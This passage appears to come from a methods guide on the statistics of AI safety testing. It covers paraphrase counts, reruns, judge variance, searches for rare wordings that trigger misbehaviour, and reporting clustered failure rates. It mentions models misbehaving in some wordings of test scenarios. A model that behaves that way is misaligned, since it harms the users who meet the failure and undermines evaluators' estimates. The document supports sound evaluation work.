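Reruns are worthwhile when new wordings are expensive, for instance because people must check that each one preserves the scenario's facts and permissions. If preparing a wording costs as much as h runs, the best number of runs per wording is √(h × sampling noise/wording variance). In the pilot, sampling noise was 0.04 and wording variance was 0.02, so if a check costs as much as eight runs, the tester should run each wording four times.

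Sometimes the next call should go to a judge instead of the tested model. In Messing's safety data, disagreement between judges was the largest source of variance. Using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompt versions and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### What paraphrases are good for

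Testing several paraphrases keeps one odd wording from deciding a scenario's result. If a model misbehaves in 40% of the wordings of a scenario, a tester who uses one wording has a 60% chance of missing the problem. With five wordings the chance is 8%, and with ten it is below 1%. A handful of wordings is therefore enough to find most scenarios with similar failure rates.

Using many paraphrases helps testers find rare triggers. If one wording in a hundred makes the model misbehave, 50 wordings have a 39% chance of including a trigger and 300 have a 95% chance. Testers do not need a design effect here, because a single repeatable failure proves that the model can misbehave in that scenario. The paraphrases still need to differ. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* warns that near-identical paraphrases conceal the effects of wording, and recommends varying features such as order, framing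 and output format after deciding what must stay the same.

A tester who keeps adding paraphrases to the scenarios that seem most likely to produce a failure may find a prompt that triggers one. This shows that the failure is possible, but the share of prompts that trigger it may be a poor estimate of how often users would see it. The tester should report this search separately from the misbehaviour rate.

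### What to report

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, reports most of the figures needed to count its cases. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each, for a total of 2,400 answers. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. The study resampled whole prompts to calculate intervals for the sources that the models cited. It did not apply the same correction to comparisons between models, because all four had answered the same prompts.

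Such detail is uncommon in safety testing. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. A report on a suite with paraphrased scenarios should state:

- whether the rate is about these scenarios or scenarios of this kind, and how the testers chose them
- the number of scenarios, wordings per scenario and runs per wording
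- who or what wrote the paraphrases, and how the testers checked them
- which system prompts, templates, tools and judges the scenarios share
- the number of failures in each scenario, as well as the total
- ρ, its interval and the data it came from
- an interval or upper bound that allows for clustering, and the method behind it

Kaur's reporting template also includes the exact bound for the nominal number of tests, next to one adjusted for clustering. If no tests fail in the running example, the unadjusted bound is 0.3%, and readers might quote it alone. It would be safer to put the adjusted bound first and label the other as valid only if all the prompts are independent.

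The number of failures in each scenario is the most useful item on the list, because readers can use it to calculate the clustered standard error and ρ. For the running example, one sentence is enough to give these counts: "The model misbehaved in 20 of the 50 paraphrases of each of five scenarios, and in none of the paraphrases of the other fifteen."
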